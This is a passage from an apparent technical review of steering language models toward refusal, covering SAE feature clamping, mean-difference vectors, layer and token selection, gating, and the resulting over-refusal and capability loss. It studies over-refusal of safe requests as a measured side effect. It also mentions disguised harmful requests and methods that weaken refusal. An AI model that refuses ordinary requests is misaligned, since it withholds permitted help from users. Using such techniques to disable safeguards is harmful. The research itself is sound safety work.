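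A weak clamp did little against attacks in which a second model rewrites the request in plausible language. Clamping feature 22373 alone at 4 cut their success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, and it took a clamp of 12 to reach 10.0%. The side effects of steering thus depend on which attacks a deployer wants to stop. The results also omit the over-refusal rate at the weak clamps, so even these may make the model refuse more safe requests.

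### Why accuracy fell

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the benchmark scores fell because the model refused to answer some questions, and they found no refusals. Accuracy fell in every MMLU subject, including ones with no connection to harm. In marketing, it fell from 89% to 41% with the clamp at 12. The smallest drop was 5 points, in college mathematics, but the unsteered model scored only 35% there and guessing gives 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

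The steered model also chose answer C far more often than the other three. A bias like this can lower a multiple-choice score even if the model retains the knowledge being tested. It can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

To test whether refusal features are especially harmful to ability, O'Brien and colleagues amplified an unrelated feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal. This also reduced accuracy, in some cases more than amplifying the refusal feature did. The model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and it discussed Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription. The researchers conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Testing one other feature is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it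 does make it less likely that the losses are specific to refusal.

The philosophy feature also raised refusals of safe prompts to 30% in the search on 250 prompts, although it lowered refusals of unsafe ones. The classifier may have counted some philosophical digressions as refusals. If so, some of the refusals of safe prompts measured with feature 22373 may also be replies that failed to answer for other reasons.

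SAE reconstruction error explains little of the accuracy lost under steering. When O'Brien and colleagues passed the activations through the SAE without steering, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points, which is at most a quarter of the loss at a clamp of 10. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.2 points, so reconstruction error explains none of the loss on that benchmark. They say they add the error back when steering, which should remove even the small MMLU loss.

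Constant clamping is a more plausible cause, because it adds the feature's decoder direction at full strength to text where the feature is normally inactive. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried multiplying the feature's existing value, so that the effect would be largest where the feature was already active. Multiplying by 100 left accuracy almost unchanged, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, far below the score from guessing, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

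However, the test doesn't rule out constant clamping as a cause of the side effects. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's value before the SAE set weak activations to zero, so large factors amplified them on ordinary questions. A fairer test would have changed the feature only where it stayed active after that step.

The size of the SAE and the choice of layer are also possible causes. A dictionary of 24,576 features is small, and a larger one might separate refusal from whatever else feature 22373 represents. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because its SAE had by far the lowest training loss of those they trained, but training loss doesn't measure how much damage steering refusal does at a given layer.

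### The choice of feature

The rule for choosing the feature probably made the results worse. In a search on 250 prompts, O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts, which was feature 22373, at 97%. It also had the highest over-refusal rate of all 52 candidates, at 65%. Feature 20528, which ranked second at 84%, had an over-refusal rate of only 18%.

On the full WildGuard test, clamping feature 20528 at 12 raised the refusal rate to 79.1% for unsafe prompts and 19.5% for safe ones. Refusals of safe prompts rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each point gained on unsafe prompts, compared with 1.1 for feature 22373 clamped at 10. GSM8K accuracy was also higher than with feature 22373, at 76.9%, while MMLU accuracy was about the same, at 57.5%. Part of the advantage may come from weaker steering, since feature 20528 also produced fewer refusals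 of unsafe prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, again training an SAE at layer 6 and finding the features in the same way. This replication allows a better comparison because two features happened to reach the same refusal rate on unsafe prompts.

| Measure | No steering | Feature 28305 at 1.5 | Feature 28305 at 2.0 | Feature 28305 at 2.5 | Feature 22992 at 2.5 |
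|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 59.8% | 72.8% | 76.5% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 3.1% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.0% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 68.7% | 69.0% | 67.3% | 64.6% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 78.9% | 81.4% | 76.6% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

Amplifying either feature 28305 at strength 2.0 or feature 22992 at strength 2.5 made Llama refuse 76.5% of unsafe prompts, with similar over-refusal. But GSM8K accuracy was 76.6% with the first and 38.9% with the second, a difference that comparing only refusal rates would miss.

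O'Brien and colleagues present the results at a clamp of 2.5 as evidence that the same trade-off holds in Llama. It does, but weaker clamps look considerably better than any single-feature result they report for Phi-3 Mini. Clamping feature 28305 at 1.5 raises wanted refusals by 13 points and unwanted ones by 3.8. It lowers the MMLU score by 2.4 points, with no loss on the other two benchmarks. The useful range is narrow, however, as GSM8K accuracy drops to 7.1% at a clamp of 3.0.

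The detailed results give an over-refusal rate of 8.0% on XSTest at 2.5, the same as without steering. The main results give 60.65%, but this is almost certainly a copying error, since the number is identical to the GSM8K accuracy.

### Refusal features in Qwen3

He and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models and SAEs trained on the activations of chat models. They steered at a middle layer, chosen for its effect on refusal rather than its SAE's training loss. One might have expected both changes to help. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering. The last two tests combine harmless Alpaca instructions with harmful requests from several collections.

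| Model and test | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Unwanted points per wanted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, XSTest | 59.5% to 76.0% | 4.4% to 9.6% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3% to 40.1% | 4.3% to 18.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, XSTest | 68.5% to 95.0% | 3.2% to 51.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuard | 40.5% to 54.9% | 4.4% to 30.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Alpaca and harmful requests | 41.7% to 66.7% | 0.9% to 10.6% | 0.4 |
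| Qwen3 4B, Alpaca and harmful requests | 76.0% to 93.0% | 0.8% to 28.5% | 1.6 |

The result on Alpaca is the most worrying for a deployer, because the steered 4B model refused more than a quarter of these everyday instructions, which have nothing suspicious about them. He and colleagues wanted the model to refuse whether or not a request was harmful, so their results show what a feature does when nobody selects it for specificity to harmful requests.

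As a control, steering the 4B model with a random feature left refusals of safe prompts at 3.1% on XSTest and 4.3% on Alpaca. A general disturbance of the model would therefore not have produced the over-refusal, at least as measured by stock phrases. He and colleagues did not measure general ability during steering, so the control cannot show whether any was lost. They found that refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at a moderate steering strength and fell almost to zero at higher ones, probably because the replies had become incoherent.

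### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate on several benchmarks is slow, so Duan tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. The main measure of side effects is

collateral per effect = (number of later features that change by more than 0.05) / (size of the change in the output scores)

A clean feature changes what the model writes while disturbing few other features. For a small push of strength a along the decoder direction d, the change in a later feature is roughly

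Δu ≈ a·(g·d)

where g is the gradient of that feature's activation with respect to the residual stream. A direction that lines up with many such gradients will disturb many features. Duan doesn't compute these gradients, and instead trains a regression on cheaper statistics, such as crowding and direct effect on the output. The regression then ranks features that it has not seen.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the features ranked as clean had about a quarter less collateral, but their effects were no more consistent from one text to another, which was Duan's other measure. In GPT-2 small, the clean features were better on both measures. In Pythia 70M, they were better only on consistency, and in Gemma 2 2B, the collateral score improved by just 4%.

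These are useful gains for a method that needs no trial steering, but they may not carry over to refusal. Duan added each direction at a strength of 1 to only the last token of short Wikipedia extracts, while refusal steering usually applies to the whole reply. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral shrank when Duan doubled the strength. Duan also did not test the models on MMLU or GSM8K, and disturbing fewer features doesn't guarantee better answers there.

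Duan also replaced Llama's SAE dictionary of about 32,000 features with one of 128,000. The regression still predicted side effects, but choosing features by its ranking became less reliable. A larger dictionary may still contain a cleaner refusal feature, but it could be harder to find.

### Suppressing harmful features as well

All the main experiments so far amplify one feature at a time. Arad and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and suggest that combinations of features might steer better. The method in *REINS* combines two kinds of feature:

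1. The model starts a reply without steering. From up to 32 tokens of this hidden draft, the software estimates which features most support the harmful answer, using gradients.
2. It discards the draft and generates the real reply with the strongest of these features set to zero. For Qwen3.5 4B, there are 12.
3. For the first eight tokens of that reply, it also amplifies two refusal features, which are the same for every prompt.

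The refusal features come from a stricter search than O'Brien and colleagues used. Each candidate's basic score is

score = r − max(n, u)

where r is its average activation on refusals, n on ordinary answers and u on harmful answers. A feature that is active whenever the assistant speaks gets a low score, even if it is very active during refusals.

The main test used 300 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as help with a film script. Without steering, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B, which has no chat training, gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them and refused 3.7%. With both suppression and amplified refusal features, it gave harmful answers to 26.3% and refused 63.7%. Suppression alone mostly produced replies that were harmless but didn't refuse, while amplifying the refusal features alone left many harmful answers.

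On matched safe prompts, over-refusal rose from 3.7% to 22.3%, or about 0.3 points for each point gained in refusing harmful requests. That ratio is much better than feature 22373's, but the comparison favors this method because the base model refused almost nothing to begin with, so it had far more room for wanted refusals than Phi-3 Mini did. On Gemma 3 1B, a chat model, refusals of harmful requests rose only from 3.0% to 21.3%, and the share of unusable replies rose from 0.3% to 8.0%.

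The effect on ability depends heavily on the test. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. But the score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation out of ten, fell from 7.3 to 3.2, and the share of prompts on which the model followed strict formatting instructions fell from 42% to 21%. The multiple-choice results support the paper's claim that the method "largely preserves general capabilities", but the conversation and formatting results do not.

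*REINS* also reports that a baseline named after O'Brien and colleagues left 65.0% of answers harmful. That baseline suppresses 40 features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified one refusal feature. The baseline's poor result is therefore not evidence against their method.

### Steering only on flagged prompts

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the side effects of steering most when they clamped feature 22373 at 12 only for prompts that a classifier judged unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, or about 0.1 percentage points of unwanted refusal for each point of wanted refusal. MMLU accuracy was 66.2% and GSM8K accuracy was 84.7%. WildGuard's developers also built the classifier, so it may do less well on prompts from other sources.

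*REINS* uses a similar gate, which compares the SAE features active on a prompt with those typical of harmful prompts. The gate cut over-refusal from 22.3% to 4.7% and restored the MT-Bench score to 7.2, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 62.7%.

With a gate this accurate, it is less clear what steering adds. The gate in *REINS* opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts, so replying with a fixed refusal whenever it opened would have blocked nearly all of them, while the steered model refused only 62.7%. Steering has the advantage when the gate opens on a safe request by mistake. A fixed refusal would block every such request, but the model still answered two thirds of the matched safe prompts normally when the method steered on all of them.

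## Choosing the layer and the token position

O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini at layer 6 because the SAE for that layer had the lowest training loss, but this doesn't show where refusal is easiest to control. With a mean difference or a probe, an engineer can choose any layer and token position, and a bad choice can produce a vector with almost no effect. Different selection methods mostly agree on the best layer for a given model. The token position seems to affect what the vector represents. A vector taken at the end of the user's request mostly represents whether the request is harmful, while one taken at the end of the chat template mostly represents whether the model is about to refuse.

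### Why each site gives a different vector

A site here means one layer combined with one token position. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the mean difference at a fixed position changes by a sum of the same kind:

v(next layer) = v + (layer's average output on harmful prompts − its average output on harmless prompts)

Suppose v is (2, 0), as in the toy example, and the layer adds (0.5, 1) to the average harmful activation and (0.5, 0) to the average harmless one. The next layer's vector is then (2, 1). Each layer usually changes the vector only a little, but the changes add up over dozens of layers.

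The vectors also grow longer in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that the mean difference between a compliant and an evasive persona in Llama 3.1 8B has a length of 0.1 before the first layer, 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 after the last layer. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that the activations of Qwen2.5 7B also grow quickly in the early layers and again near the output. A steering strength that works at one layer may therefore be far too weak or too strong at another.

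No such sum connects the vectors at different token positions, because information moves between positions only through attention. The comparison is also cleaner at the template tokens, which are the same in every prompt, than at the last token of a request, which may be a full stop, a question mark or a word.

### The selection rule from 2024

For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Arditi and colleagues had 160 candidate vectors, one for each layer and post-instruction token. Generating full replies with each one would be slow, so they scored candidates by the first token of the reply:

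s = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as "I" for Llama 3. A score of zero means that a refusal opening is as likely as not. They tested each candidate on held-out prompts and kept it only if it met three conditions:

- Adding the vector raises the average score on harmless prompts above zero.
- Removing its direction shifts the model's predictions on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence below 0.1.
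- The vector comes from the first 80% of the layers.

From the remaining candidates, they took the one whose removal weakened refusal the most. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

This rule suits a study of whether refusal depends on a single direction. It is less suitable for a deployer who only wants to add the vector, because it ranks candidates by the effect of removing them and checks only removal for side effects. Such a deployer would do better to rank candidates by how well they induce refusal, and to measure the divergence on neutral text with the vector added.

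### Why late layers mostly hold the opening words

After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token t by taking the dot product of the activation h with that token's output vector uₜ. If we ignore a rescaling step, adding the scaled steering vector a·v to h just before scoring changes the score by a·(uₜ·v).

In the model's final layers, the activation at the last template token mainly encodes the first word of the reply. That word is often "I" for harmful prompts and something like "Here" for harmless ones, so the mean difference is close to the output vector for "I" minus that for "Here". Adding it makes "I" more likely without changing how the model has interpreted the request.

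Such a vector could do very well on the score above, which depends only on the first token. But a reply that opens with "I" isn't necessarily a refusal; *COSMIC* gives the counterexample "I can do that!" Adding the vector throughout the reply may also keep pushing the model toward the same word and make the text incoherent. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because they wanted a direction for something more general than particular words.

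### The sites they chose

The table shows nine of the 13 models, ordered by relative depth. Layer numbers start at zero. The last column gives the average score s on harmless prompts with the vector added.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Template token | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | Last | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | Fifth from the end | 0.1 |
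| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Fifth from the end | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | Last | 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | Last | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | Second from the end | 6.7 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Fifth from the end | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | Last | 2.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | Last | 1.9 |

The best layer varies from a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the model. Even within the Llama 2 family, it ranges from 26% to 65%, so an engineer can't safely copy a layer number, or even a relative depth, from one model to another. Qwen 72B's best layer is just below the cutoff at layer 64, so the search might have chosen a later layer without that limit.

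Nine of the 13 vectors came from the last template token. Both Llama 3 vectors came from the fifth-to-last token, the marker that closes the user's turn directly after the request.

The rule's weakness for a deployer is that it accepts any vector with a refusal score above zero. Llama 3 70B's vector passed with a score of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of only about 53% that the reply opens like a refusal. A score of 7.7 corresponds to a probability above 99.9%. A different site might induce refusal much better in Llama 3 70B.

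### Choosing a site without reading the reply

*COSMIC*, from 2025, replaces the score based on opening words with a comparison of activations. It considers every layer and the last five template tokens, and then works in three steps:

1. Find the 10% of layers where the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least similar. These layers serve as measuring points.
2. For each candidate, add the vector on harmless prompts and remove its direction on harmful prompts. Record the average activations at the measuring points.
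3. Choose the candidate with the highest total of two cosine similarities. One compares the steered harmless prompts with ordinary harmful prompts, and the other compares the altered harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones.

A good vector should thus make each kind of prompt look like the other kind inside the model. The method keeps the limits on late layers and KL divergence, and adds a check for the last template token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity for the other four tokens peaks between layers 25 and 35, while for the last token it rises sharply at later layers. This is probably because the last token is right next to the position where the activations are measured, so a change there can greatly affect the measurement without affecting refusal. *COSMIC* therefore discards last-token candidates from layers later than the typical peak for the other four.

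The table compares layers and token positions for six newer models. Token −1 is the last token of the template. The affine edit is Marshall and colleagues' method, which measures from the average activation on harmless prompts.

| Model | Arditi and colleagues' rule, plain addition | COSMIC, plain addition | COSMIC, affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 12, token −5 | Layer 11, token −1 | Layer 12, token −1 |
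| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 11, token −5 | Layer 10, token −5 | Layer 14, token −2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Layer 25, token −5 | Layer 25, token −5 | Layer 32, token −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 15, token −1 | Layer 15, token −1 | Layer 19, token −4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Layer 50, token −3 | Layer 49, token −3 | Layer 57, token −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 23, token −1 | Layer 23, token −2 | Layer 24, token −2 |

For plain addition, the two rules agree to within one layer on every model in the table, although one uses words and the other uses activations. This is good evidence that the best layer depends on the model rather than the scoring method. The rules agree less often on the token, so several template tokens may work about equally well. In all six models, the best layer for the affine edit is later than for plain addition, so the best layer also depends on how the engineer applies the vector.

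The search can fail. In Gemma 2 27B, where harmful and harmless prompts have unusually similar average activations, *COSMIC* chose layer 0 for plain addition, and the resulting vector induced almost no refusals. With the affine edit it chose layer 21, and the model refused 76% of harmless test prompts. The affine edit also induced fewer refusals in the larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The refusal rate on these prompts fell from 98% in Llama 3.1 8B to 30% in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 95% in Qwen2.5 7B to 63% in Qwen2.5 72B.

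The main advantage of comparing activations is that it doesn't depend on how refusals are worded. *COSMIC* tested this with a system prompt that told each model to answer everything with the same refusal sentence, so replies to harmful and harmless prompts no longer differed. When the system prompt applied only to the prompts used for choosing a site, the method picked the same site as before in 10 of 12 cases.

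When it also affected the prompts used to compute the vectors, the results varied by model. With the affine edit, Qwen2.5 72B's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 63% to 1%. We would expect this if both averages now contained the same refusal signal and the subtraction cancelled it. But Llama 3.1 8B still refused 96% of harmless prompts, so its vector must have contained something other than the difference between refusing and answering. Harmfulness is an obvious candidate.

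### Harmfulness at the end of the request

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives more direct evidence that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template. The model can use the whole request at both positions, so any difference comes from what it does between them.

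Harmfulness and refusal go together on most prompts, so it is impossible to tell from those prompts which of the two an activation represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They formed two reference clusters from the ordinary cases, refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests, and checked which cluster each exception was closer to.

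At the last request token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last template token, both kinds of exception grouped by whether the model answered or refused. Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring positions, but both kinds grouped by harmfulness in all the models only at the last request token.

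The model seems to have assessed the request by the time it ends, and to decide whether to refuse while processing the template tokens that follow. Consistent with this, chat models refuse harmful requests less often when those tokens are missing.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters alone can't establish this, because the last template token might also represent harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged the exceptions by then. To test this possibility, they took a harmfulness direction from the last request token and a refusal direction from the last template token. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't show whether the directions did different things.

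### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues separated the two directions by asking the model whether a request could cause harm instead of asking it to carry the request out. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and wording, because the correct answer is an agreeable word when the request is harmful and a word that resembles a refusal when it is harmless.

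| Request | Unsteered answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that a cake could cause harm. This direction therefore does more than promote refusal words, which would have pushed the answer toward "No". Adding the refusal direction pushes the answer toward "No" even when the question is about a bomb, where "No" is wrong. The two directions have opposite effects on the answer, although both make the model refuse ordinary requests.

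A reader of the online summary objected to calling these "No" answers refusals, because a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction only produces "No", this might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

Zhao agreed that the refusal rate in this task is the rate of "No" answers, and said that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. During training, a model may learn to refuse by using certain words, and the direction seems mostly to carry the signal to produce them. Whether models also represent the more general idea of declining to answer remains open. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between the two words. Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like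 "No".

The objection weakens the claim that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. In the cake example, "No" is both the correct answer and the word that the refusal direction promotes. If the direction had also made the model slightly more likely to judge the example harmful, the push toward "No" could have hidden that change. The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, because that direction moved the answer away from refusal words.

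Still, the result may help explain why Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous. Arditi and colleagues took the steering vector in that example from the last template token, where refusal seems to be more prominent than harmfulness. This makes it somewhat more likely that the vector caused the refusal and the model then made up a reason, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test Gemma.

For a deployer, adding the harmfulness direction looks riskier than adding the refusal direction, because it changes how the model represents the request and could put false warnings into replies that aren't refusals. But Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a vector taken from the end of the request might have the advantage of raising refusals in one category more than in others. They don't report a test of this.

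The last request token is also useful for detection. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, that labels a request by which cluster its activation is closer to. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get an answer from Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. A system that steers only on flagged prompts could detect harmful requests at this token and take its steering vector from the template.

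### Which layers to steer

An engineer who wants to steer several layers needs a rule for choosing them. Dang and Ngo first compute a mean difference at every layer and keep the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. They call this direction d and steer only the layers where the harmful average m₁ and the harmless average m₀ fall on opposite sides of zero along it:

(m₁·d)·(m₀·d) < 0

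In Qwen2.5 7B, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are both near zero along d in the early layers. They separate clearly in the middle layers, where the harmful average is positive and the harmless average is negative. The separation persists in the late layers but weakens.

The rule suits Dang and Ngo's steering method, which rotates the activation around zero without changing its length, better than it suits plain addition. In the toy example, the averages along the first axis are 3 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. Both are positive, so the rule would skip this layer, even though adding (2, 0) there moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one. For addition, the gap between the averages relative to the spread within each group would be a better guide than their signs. Dang and Ngo mostly tested how well the method weakens refusal, so its value for inducing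 refusal is unclear.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examines the order in which layers contribute to a refusal. Zhong and Li found that adding a vector for a compliant persona makes models refuse far fewer harmful requests. They then also added a refusal vector, at layers before or after the persona vector's layer, to see where it could restore refusal.

| Condition | Harmful prompts refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful prompts refused, Qwen2.5 7B |
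|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector only | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Refusal vector added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal vector added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Refusal vector added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

Zhong and Li had first checked that adding the refusal vector at layer 14 makes an otherwise unsteered model refuse harmless requests, so layer 14 was not simply a bad place to add it. They conclude that the model computes refusal in earlier layers, and that the persona affects whether later layers express it. With the persona vector and the late refusal vectors both active, the models still answered all 50 harmless test questions. This is an encouraging sign that the refusal vectors don't block harmless requests, but the persona vector partly opposes them, and without it the models might refuse some of those questions.

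The refusal rates don't clearly show that steering failed at layer 14, because Zhong and Li detect refusals by stock phrases. They also had GPT-4o rate the harmful detail in each reply from 0 to 3. Adding the refusal vector at layer 14 cut Llama's average rating from 0.61 to 0.01 and Qwen's from 0.99 to 0.01, so the steered models had mostly stopped giving harmful answers. They may have produced incoherent text or refused in words that the phrase list missed.

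Some of the other evidence for a late stage is also weaker than it looks. Refusal in Llama recovered most, to 96.8%, when Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, but this largely undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, and four layers later to only 49.8%. These two results are more informative because they suggest that the persona vector takes effect within a few layers. The best layer for an ordinary assistant may not be the best for a model that also has a persona vector, so an engineer who combines the two should repeat the search.

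### Positions inside the reply

So far, every vector has come from a position before the reply begins. *HARC* (2026) extends the analysis to the reply itself and finds that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even after failing to recognise the request as harmful. Harmfulness and refusal directions at prompt and reply positions worked in five model families and at two model sizes without separate tuning for each architecture.

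This matters for requests that look harmful only as the answer develops. A check at the end of the request would miss them, but one that runs during the reply could turn steering on partway. *HARC* instead uses its finding to fine-tune the model, linking the two directions at both prompt and reply positions so that recognising harm leads to refusal. It reports the best balance of safety, ability and usability among the safety methods compared, with no increase in over-refusal.

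In reasoning models, the chain of thought comes between the template and the answer, so the last template token may come thousands of tokens before any refusal. There is little evidence on which position to use instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) finds that harmful and harmless prompts differ most along the refusal direction at layers 25 to 35 of Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, but it measured this without a chain of thought.

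The end of the template may not be enough for a reasoning model. The model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, yet the activations at the prompt's positions are the same on every run, so they can't determine which will happen. At least for such borderline prompts, the outcome depends partly on the reasoning, so a vector or classifier meant to capture the final decision would probably have to use positions inside the reasoning.

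### Reading in one place and adding in another

After choosing the site to read the vector from, the engineer still has to decide where to add it. Arditi and colleagues add it at every token, which assumes that the direction has a similar effect at each one. Their results suggest that this assumption often holds well enough to induce refusal, but we can't infer the side effects from that. An engineer who wants to limit side effects can try adding the vector at fewer tokens while still reading it from the original site.

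Additions at several layers accumulate because each one carries forward. Adding the full mean difference at layer 10 and again at layer 11 can move the activation by nearly twice the gap between harmless and harmful prompts, so the strength at each layer should usually be lower than when steering at a single layer. The direction may also need to change from layer to layer. Dang and Ngo use one direction at every layer they steer, while Lee and colleagues compute a new one for each layer. Separate directions follow the model's changing representation more closely but give the engineer more vectors to check.

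Layer numbering and batching can both put a vector in the wrong place. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so a vector from the output of layer 14 belongs at the input of layer 15. An engineer who copies a layer number from a paper needs to know whether it refers to the layer's input or output, and *COSMIC* converts earlier results for this reason. When software processes several prompts in a batch, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. Zhong and Li found that steered models gave systematically different results in batches than one prompt at a time, probably because the steering interacted with attention to the filler, so they ran every prompt separately.

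## Whether different sources yield the same direction

Two vectors can both make a model refuse even if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, is low. Other experiments are needed to test whether they act through the same parts of the model and change its replies in similar ways. Vectors with the same direction have the same effects when added at the same layer and strength, but vectors with different directions may also have similar effects. In the studies so far, refusal vectors with modest cosine similarities mostly act through the same parts of the model and raise refusal rates in similar ways, but they differ more in how the model words its refusals. None of these studies compares a mean difference, a probe and an SAE feature on direction, the parts of the model they act through and their effect on replies.

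### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose the later layers in the toy example respond only to the first number. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 3) then have the same effect on the model's output, although their cosine similarity is only 0.55.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

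change in scores ≈ a·J·v

where J is a table of how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes. If J·u = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect to a first approximation. A model with thousands of activation dimensions probably has many such vectors u, at least approximately, so an engineer can't work back from a change in behaviour to a single direction. The argument holds for small pushes, and J differs from prompt to prompt, so a component that does nothing on one request may do something on another.

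Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. They compared mean differences with principal components for five traits, including formality and truthfulness but not refusal. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the effects would also be similar if both vectors did very little. That may be the case for the sentiment vectors, which had the cosine of −0.54, since partly opposed vectors are unlikely to push sentiment equally hard in the same direction.

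Cosine similarity can also be a good guide to a direction's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the probe and the mean difference, and found this was mostly true for truthfulness and sentiment.

### Eleven refusal directions in one model

Joad and colleagues computed mean differences for eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that the model can't fulfil because they treat it as a person or need something it doesn't support, such as audio. Two more cover requests too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and the last comes from XSTest. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts that the model answered from the average on 32 prompts that it refused.

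The paper describes cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions as typical for Gemma 2 9B. The values in its full table of 55 pairs are more spread out, with 18 in that range, 26 above it and 11 below, and a median of 0.57. The six safety directions are fairly close to one another (0.51 to 0.92), while the directions for XSTest and for incomplete requests are almost at a right angle (−0.06).

Sampling noise explains little of the difference between directions. Recomputing a direction from other prompts of the same kind gave an average cosine similarity between versions of 0.96 to 0.99.

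The choice of which prompts to contrast matters more than the source. Joad and colleagues also subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts that the model answered from the average on harmless prompts that it wrongly refused. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, even though the source, model, layer and token position were the same. Two mean differences can therefore be further apart than vectors from different sources, so a comparison of sources has to use the same prompts for each.

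Some of the distance between the eleven directions probably comes from how the prompts were written. An incomplete request looks different from a request for help with a crime, however the model responds. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The model should refuse if the person is fictional, because it can't know the answer, or if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these prompts has a near-identical partner that the model should answer.

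With prompts matched this way, the directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, including 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B. In that same model, Joad and colleagues' four directions for unanswerable requests have an average cosine of only 0.47 with their six safety directions. The two studies don't cover quite the same refusals, and Son and colleagues report the layer where the match is closest, which raises their cosines. Still, the gap suggests that loosely matched prompts make refusal directions look more different than they are.

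Probes can also transfer better one way than the other, which a single cosine can't show. Son and colleagues trained a probe on safety refusals, and it was right on 80% to 86% of the prompts about missing knowledge. A probe trained on missing knowledge was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give about 50%. For a single probe meant to detect both kinds of refusal, safety refusals are therefore the better training data, and a mix of both kinds is better still.

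### Whether the eleven directions raise refusal alike

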